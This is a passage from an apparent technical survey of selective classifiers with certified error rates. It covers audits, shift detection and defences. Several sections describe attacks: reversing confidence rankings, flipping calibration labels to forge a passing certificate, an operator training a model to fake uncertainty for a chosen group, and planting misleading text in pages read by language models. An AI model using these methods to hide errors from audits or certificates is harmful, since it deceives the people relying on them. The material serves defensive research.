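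Audits work only if labels arrive quickly. An accountant can check a receipt the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The audited sample must also include inputs the classifier accepted. In many systems people review only the inputs it declines, and those labels don't directly measure the error rate among the accepted ones.

If choosing a new threshold for each batch is impractical, a smaller audit can at least detect a rise in risk. Suppose a person checks 200 random accepted answers and raises an alarm if 16 or more are wrong. If the true selective risk is still 5%, a false alarm occurs less than 5% of the time. If the risk has doubled to 10%, the audit detects the change about 86% of the time.

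### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can decline inputs that look different from the calibration data. If the user fixes the detector before calibration, it becomes part of the selection rule, and the guarantee for the original population still holds.

Suppose the classifier accepts half of the familiar inputs with a selective risk of 4%. Then one input in ten starts to come from an unfamiliar source, and the classifier accepts all of these with high confidence and gets every one wrong. Out of 1,000 inputs, it now accepts 550 and makes 118 errors, a risk of 21.5%. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs lowers this to 28 errors in 460 accepted inputs, or 6.1%. A perfect detector brings the risk back to 4%. Liang and colleagues note that detectors in general don't remove the errors on familiar inputs, and that an imperfect detector also declines some inputs that the classifier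 would have got right.

Liu and colleagues work out when unfamiliar inputs make a joint target impossible. If a share q of the new inputs is of a kind that the labelled data never contained, no valid procedure can reliably certify risk r* and coverage c_min when

q > 1 − (1 − r*) · c_min.

For a 10% risk and 60% coverage, the limit is 46% unfamiliar inputs. At that limit, the classifier can cover at most 54% of all inputs by answering familiar ones, so it must guess on another 6% to reach 60%. If all of those guesses are wrong, they alone make up 10% of its answers.

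Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* doesn't test whether a detector helps under shift, because its experiments use only unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On these images, adding a distance signal to a combination of softmax response and entropy lowered certified coverage. The signal measured how far an image's internal features lay from the average for its predicted class. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, certified coverage fell from 84.8% to 80.6%. With 250 images, it fell from 71% to zero.

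The loss came from the top of the ranking, where the 5,000 most trusted test images included 34 errors with distance added and 8 without it. This test used one network and a simple distance measure. CANARY, the distance-based score described earlier, did improve the ranking on altered and unusual images, so a distance signal can help when inputs change. A user who adds one should measure how much it worsens the ranking on familiar inputs and how much it helps with the kinds of change that are likely after deployment.

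## What can an attacker do to a guaranteed selective classifier?

The guarantee limits how common errors are among random inputs, but it doesn't make them hard to find. Suppose a classifier has a true selective risk of 1%, well below its 5% target. Out of a million different random inputs that it accepts, it will get about 10,000 wrong. An attacker who finds one of these can submit it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time. More calibration data wouldn't help, because the guarantee is already correct for the population it describes.

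Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, demonstrated this on handwritten letters. SelectiveNet, the network with a trained selector, declined 21% of ordinary letters and got 0.02% of the rest wrong. For the attack, they took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet declined 24% of the inputs, and its reported error rate on the rest was 76.8%. That figure probably covers only the altered copies, because the accepted ordinary letters would keep the error rate on the whole mixture below 50%.

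What an attacker can achieve depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attacker controls | Possible attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Raise the confidence of wrong answers | Selective risk can exceed r* |
| Inputs | Push right answers below θ | Coverage falls and selective risk rises |
| Calibration labels | Hide errors | A threshold passes that should have failed |
| The model | Lower κ for chosen people | The certificate holds, but these people get no answer |

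The second attack can break the guarantee without causing new errors. Suppose the classifier accepts 600 of 1,000 inputs and gets 24 wrong, a selective risk of 4%. If an attacker lowers the confidence of half of the 576 correct answers below θ, the classifier accepts only 312 inputs, and the same 24 errors make up 7.7% of them.

### Reversing the order of confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined the two attacks on inputs. Their method makes a tiny change to each image that lowers the network's confidence if its answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. If a change would alter the answer, the method uses a smaller one. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone does not reveal the attack.

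They tested the attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with softmax response as κ. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) when each pixel could change by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. In the limited version, the attacker sees only the network's answers and designs the changes using ten other networks. The last column, calculated from the error rate, gives the AURC if every wrong answer ranked above every right one.

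| Network | Error rate | No attack | Limited access | Full access | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.553 | 0.558 |

With full access, the attack reversed EfficientNet's confidence ranking almost completely, and nearly all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were wrong. The limited attack did more damage to ResNet50 than to EfficientNet, probably because the ten stand-in networks were also ResNet50s. An ensemble of five ResNet50s was less affected than a single one, but its AURC still rose from 0.064 to 0.279.

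SelectiveNet was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, a version that answered 77.8% of images had an error rate of 0.67% on them, and the attack raised this to 8.29%. Under attack, the selector accepted almost every error, since the network got 6.46% of all images wrong and the highest possible error rate at that coverage is therefore 8.30%.

These experiments hold coverage fixed, whereas a deployed certificate has a fixed threshold θ. They therefore measure how much an attack damages the confidence ranking, not whether a particular certificate fails. The attacker also needs to know which answers are right, or have another model that can guess this well.

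Attacks on language models can be cruder. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that return a probability for each possible action, and planted misleading text in the pages they read. For one model, Jev 1.13, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but average confidence was still 83.4%. A threshold set on clean pages would offer little protection if wrong answers had such high confidence, though the study did not test a certified threshold.

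### How many false labels does it take?

An attacker who can edit the calibration set can invalidate the guarantee without changing the classifier. Suppose r* and δ are both 5%, and a threshold fixed in advance accepts 500 calibration examples. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate is 4.8% with 16 errors and 5.1% with 17, so the threshold passes with at most 16 errors. The attacker can hide an error by changing the example's label to match the classifier's wrong answer.

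| True selective risk | Expected errors in 500 | Labels to change | Share of accepted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30 | 14 | 2.8% |
| 8% | 40 | 24 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 50 | 34 | 6.8% |
| 20% | 100 | 84 | 16.8% |

If the sample happens to contain 17 errors, one changed label is enough.

An attacker can produce a false certificate by flipping labels, but has to choose them carefully. With two classes and 40 errors, flipping 24 labels at random would hide about two errors and create about 22 new ones. The count would rise to about 60, and the threshold would fail by a wider margin. Random labelling mistakes therefore tend to reduce coverage.

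If the user can be sure that at most k examples are corrupted, they can restore the guarantee by adding k to the observed error count e before computing the limit on the error rate. The clean data can't contain more than e + k errors, so a threshold that passes with e + k would also have passed on the clean data. This works for every threshold in a fixed sequence, whichever labels the attacker picks. It also covers examples that the attacker inserted or deleted, because each change can hide at most one error.

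In small samples, the allowance makes a threshold much less likely to pass. With 500 accepted examples, a threshold can pass with at most 11 recorded errors if k = 5 and six if k = 10. A threshold with a true risk of 2% passes about 97% of the time with no allowance, 70% with k = 5 and 13% with k = 10. No threshold can pass if k is above 16. The user must also assume that all the corrupted labels are among the accepted examples. If 1% of 1,000 labels may be corrupted and coverage is 50%, the allowance is ten errors in 500, or 2% of the accepted examples.

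*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) builds a similar allowance into conformal prediction sets. Its method uses the most cautious threshold that could result from changing up to k calibration labels. On CIFAR-10, with 100 to 150 calibration images, ordinary sets contained the right label 89.7% of the time. One malicious label lowered this to 87.2%, and two lowered it to 85.9%. The corrected sets stayed at 90%, but for k = 2 the average set size on clean data grew from 1.41 labels to 1.62. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also allows for inserted and deleted examples.

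All these methods need a believable k. A better protection, where possible, is a calibration set that outsiders can't edit. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses such a set for a detector that keeps learning from incoming data. In 360 test runs, most of them with outliers disguised as normal inputs, the certificate never failed. But under attack, the detector learned almost nothing from the new data and fell back on its original rule.

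### An operator who fakes uncertainty

The attacker may also be the organisation that runs the classifier. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be uncertain about these applicants, then uses that uncertainty to justify sending them into a slow review.

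The Mirage attack trains a model to give nearly equal class probabilities for a chosen group, with the right answer slightly ahead. It trains the model normally on everyone else. In one test, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay, and the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it. Accuracy for the targeted group stayed near 94%, although the training pushed the model's confidence for them towards 60%.

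A selective-risk certificate can't reveal this, because it holds for any score fixed before calibration, including an altered one. Losing 2% of applicants would barely change even a lower bound on overall coverage.

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that compares confidence with accuracy:

1. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the lender commits cryptographically to one model.
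2. The lender runs the model on these cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the results came from that model without revealing its weights.
3. The protocol groups the answers by confidence and calculates the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group.
4. The model fails if any gap exceeds a public tolerance.

In the loan test, the model's confidence for the targeted applicants was near 60% and its accuracy was near 94%, a gap of about 34 percentage points. The measured gap at that confidence level was only 11 points, presumably because the level also included applicants about whom the model really was uncertain. The audit therefore needs a tight tolerance and enough reference cases from the targeted group. If that group is missing, the audit can't detect the attack. A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent, since many networks built without it have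 inaccurate confidence values.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and an estimated 333 seconds per case for a ResNet-50 that predicts age from faces. At those rates, 1,000 cases would take seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the ResNet-50.

### When the attacker can change each input only a little

Many defences assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and can change it only within a stated distance. For a threshold fixed in advance, this leads to a worst-case version of the usual test. Sort the calibration examples into three groups:

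- those for which some permitted change produces an accepted wrong answer
- those that the classifier accepts and answers correctly after every permitted change
- all others, which the attacker can force the classifier to decline.

The worst attack turns every example in the first group into an accepted error and gets every example in the third rejected. The highest possible selective risk is therefore the size of the first group divided by the combined size of the first two, and Clopper–Pearson applies to that proportion. Suppose a threshold accepts 600 of 1,000 clean examples with 12 errors, which easily passes a 5% target. If an attack could turn 30 examples into accepted errors and 400 are safe, the worst-case error rate in the sample is 30/430, or about 7%, so the threshold fails.

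Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. Computing a network's exact robustness is coNP-hard, according to *CalCErt* (2026), which certifies limits on how badly confidence can mismatch accuracy under such changes. Researchers therefore use bounds that may count a safe example as unsafe, but never an unsafe one as safe. One method, randomised smoothing, averages the model's scores over thousands of noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input can move this average only by a limited amount.

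*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses bounds of this kind for prediction sets, adding labels until the set would contain the right one even after the worst permitted change. The sets grow quickly as the attacker becomes more powerful. In one of Zargarbashi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where the attacker could alter the calibration images, sets averaged 1.8 labels when three images could change and 7.3 of the ten possible labels when all of them could.

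*Reliable learning in challenging environments* describes a classifier that either abstains or gives an answer along with a distance. If the true labelling rule belongs to a known family, the answer is guaranteed to be correct as long as the attacker moved the input less than that distance.

Training on attacked examples is a common defence, but it doesn't provide a certificate. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave little protection against their attack, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such training can make answers more robust while making the confidence ranking worse. That paper's method trains the network to keep both its answer and its confidence stable under attack.

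An attacker can also exploit a classifier that declines whenever robustness is unproven. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned training data or triggers in the inputs made such a classifier decline many inputs. If staff can review 200 cases a day and an attack sends them 500, the system fails even though it releases no wrong answers.

### When the attacker can submit anything

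Goldwasser and colleagues removed the limit on distance. Their method handles test inputs in a batch, and the attacker may replace any of them with anything, knowing the training data and the algorithm. The true labelling rule must belong to a known family of classifiers and must not change. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier f that makes no errors on n labelled examples.
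2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with f on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the whole batch, counting only inputs not yet declined.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier exists.

The true rule is one of the classifiers in the search, and it agrees with f on the training examples. So if f answered more than a fraction ε of the batch incorrectly, the search would have continued. Rejectron also never declines a training example, so it rarely declines new inputs from the same population.

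With probability at least 1 − δ, accepted errors make up at most ε of the batch, and the rule would decline at most ε of the original inputs that the attacker could have replaced, where

ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

Here n is also the size of the batch, and d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. For d = 10, getting ε down to 5% takes about 145,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful limit for them.

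The guarantee allows the classifier to decline every input the attacker replaced. If the attacker replaced 40% of the batch, the classifier may decline up to 45% in total, leaving as little as 55% answered. The 5% limit on errors applies to the whole batch, so the selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) could be as high as 5/55, or about 9%.

Label noise weakens the result. If even the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η, no method can always keep both the error rate on test inputs and the share of ordinary inputs declined below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this bound is 5%.

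In the letters experiment, a simplified version trained a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and declined inputs that clearly came from the test batch. Thousands of near-copies of one letter stand out in a batch, though each looks normal alone. It had a low error rate and declined few ordinary letters.

Rejectron needs a training method that handles arbitrary label noise, and such training can be computationally hard. Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a method for one-sided noise is enough. Their algorithm separates the inputs by f's answer, then looks within each part for inputs that clearly don't come from the training population. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* addresses another weakness of some earlier algorithms of this kind, which decline every input after a tiny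 shift.

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a loss to each refusal, as Chow did. They prove that attacks raise the usual bound on the loss by at most the loss per refusal times the share of adversarial inputs. If an error has a loss of 1, a refusal has a loss of 0.1, and 20% of inputs are adversarial, the bound rises by at most 0.02 per input.

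### Attacks hidden in a stream

Many systems must answer each input as it arrives. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) study a stream of T inputs in which some are random draws from one population and an attacker chooses the others. The learner isn't told which are which, but it receives the true label after it responds to each input. Every wrong answer counts against it, while a refusal counts only if the input was a random draw.

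They prove that on some problems, even with a VC dimension of 1, a learner that doesn't know the population must make a total of about √T mistakes and false refusals over T inputs. Suppose a stream of 1,000,000 inputs is divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Only one block contains random draws, and the attacker makes the others look just like it, so a refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. The attacker also arranges the labels so that a guess has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Over the million inputs, the learner can therefore expect a total on the order of 1,000, whether it guesses or refuses. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel give an algorithm whose total grows roughly as T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

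*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) extended the theory to every family with a finite VC dimension when attackers choose their inputs in advance, with totals of order T^(3/4). *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) then found the best possible trade-off for such attackers. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its expected false refusals to order d · T^(1−α). On some problems, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

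Knowing the population helps a learner a lot. Blanchard and colleagues prove that with d = 10 and a million inputs, a learner with this knowledge can keep its mistakes to at most 480 and its expected false refusals to at most two, even when an attacker adapts to its answers.

These results limit the number of mistakes, not the selective risk. If the attacker injects 999,000 of the million inputs and the learner declines them all, 480 mistakes among the remaining 1,000 would still satisfy the bound.
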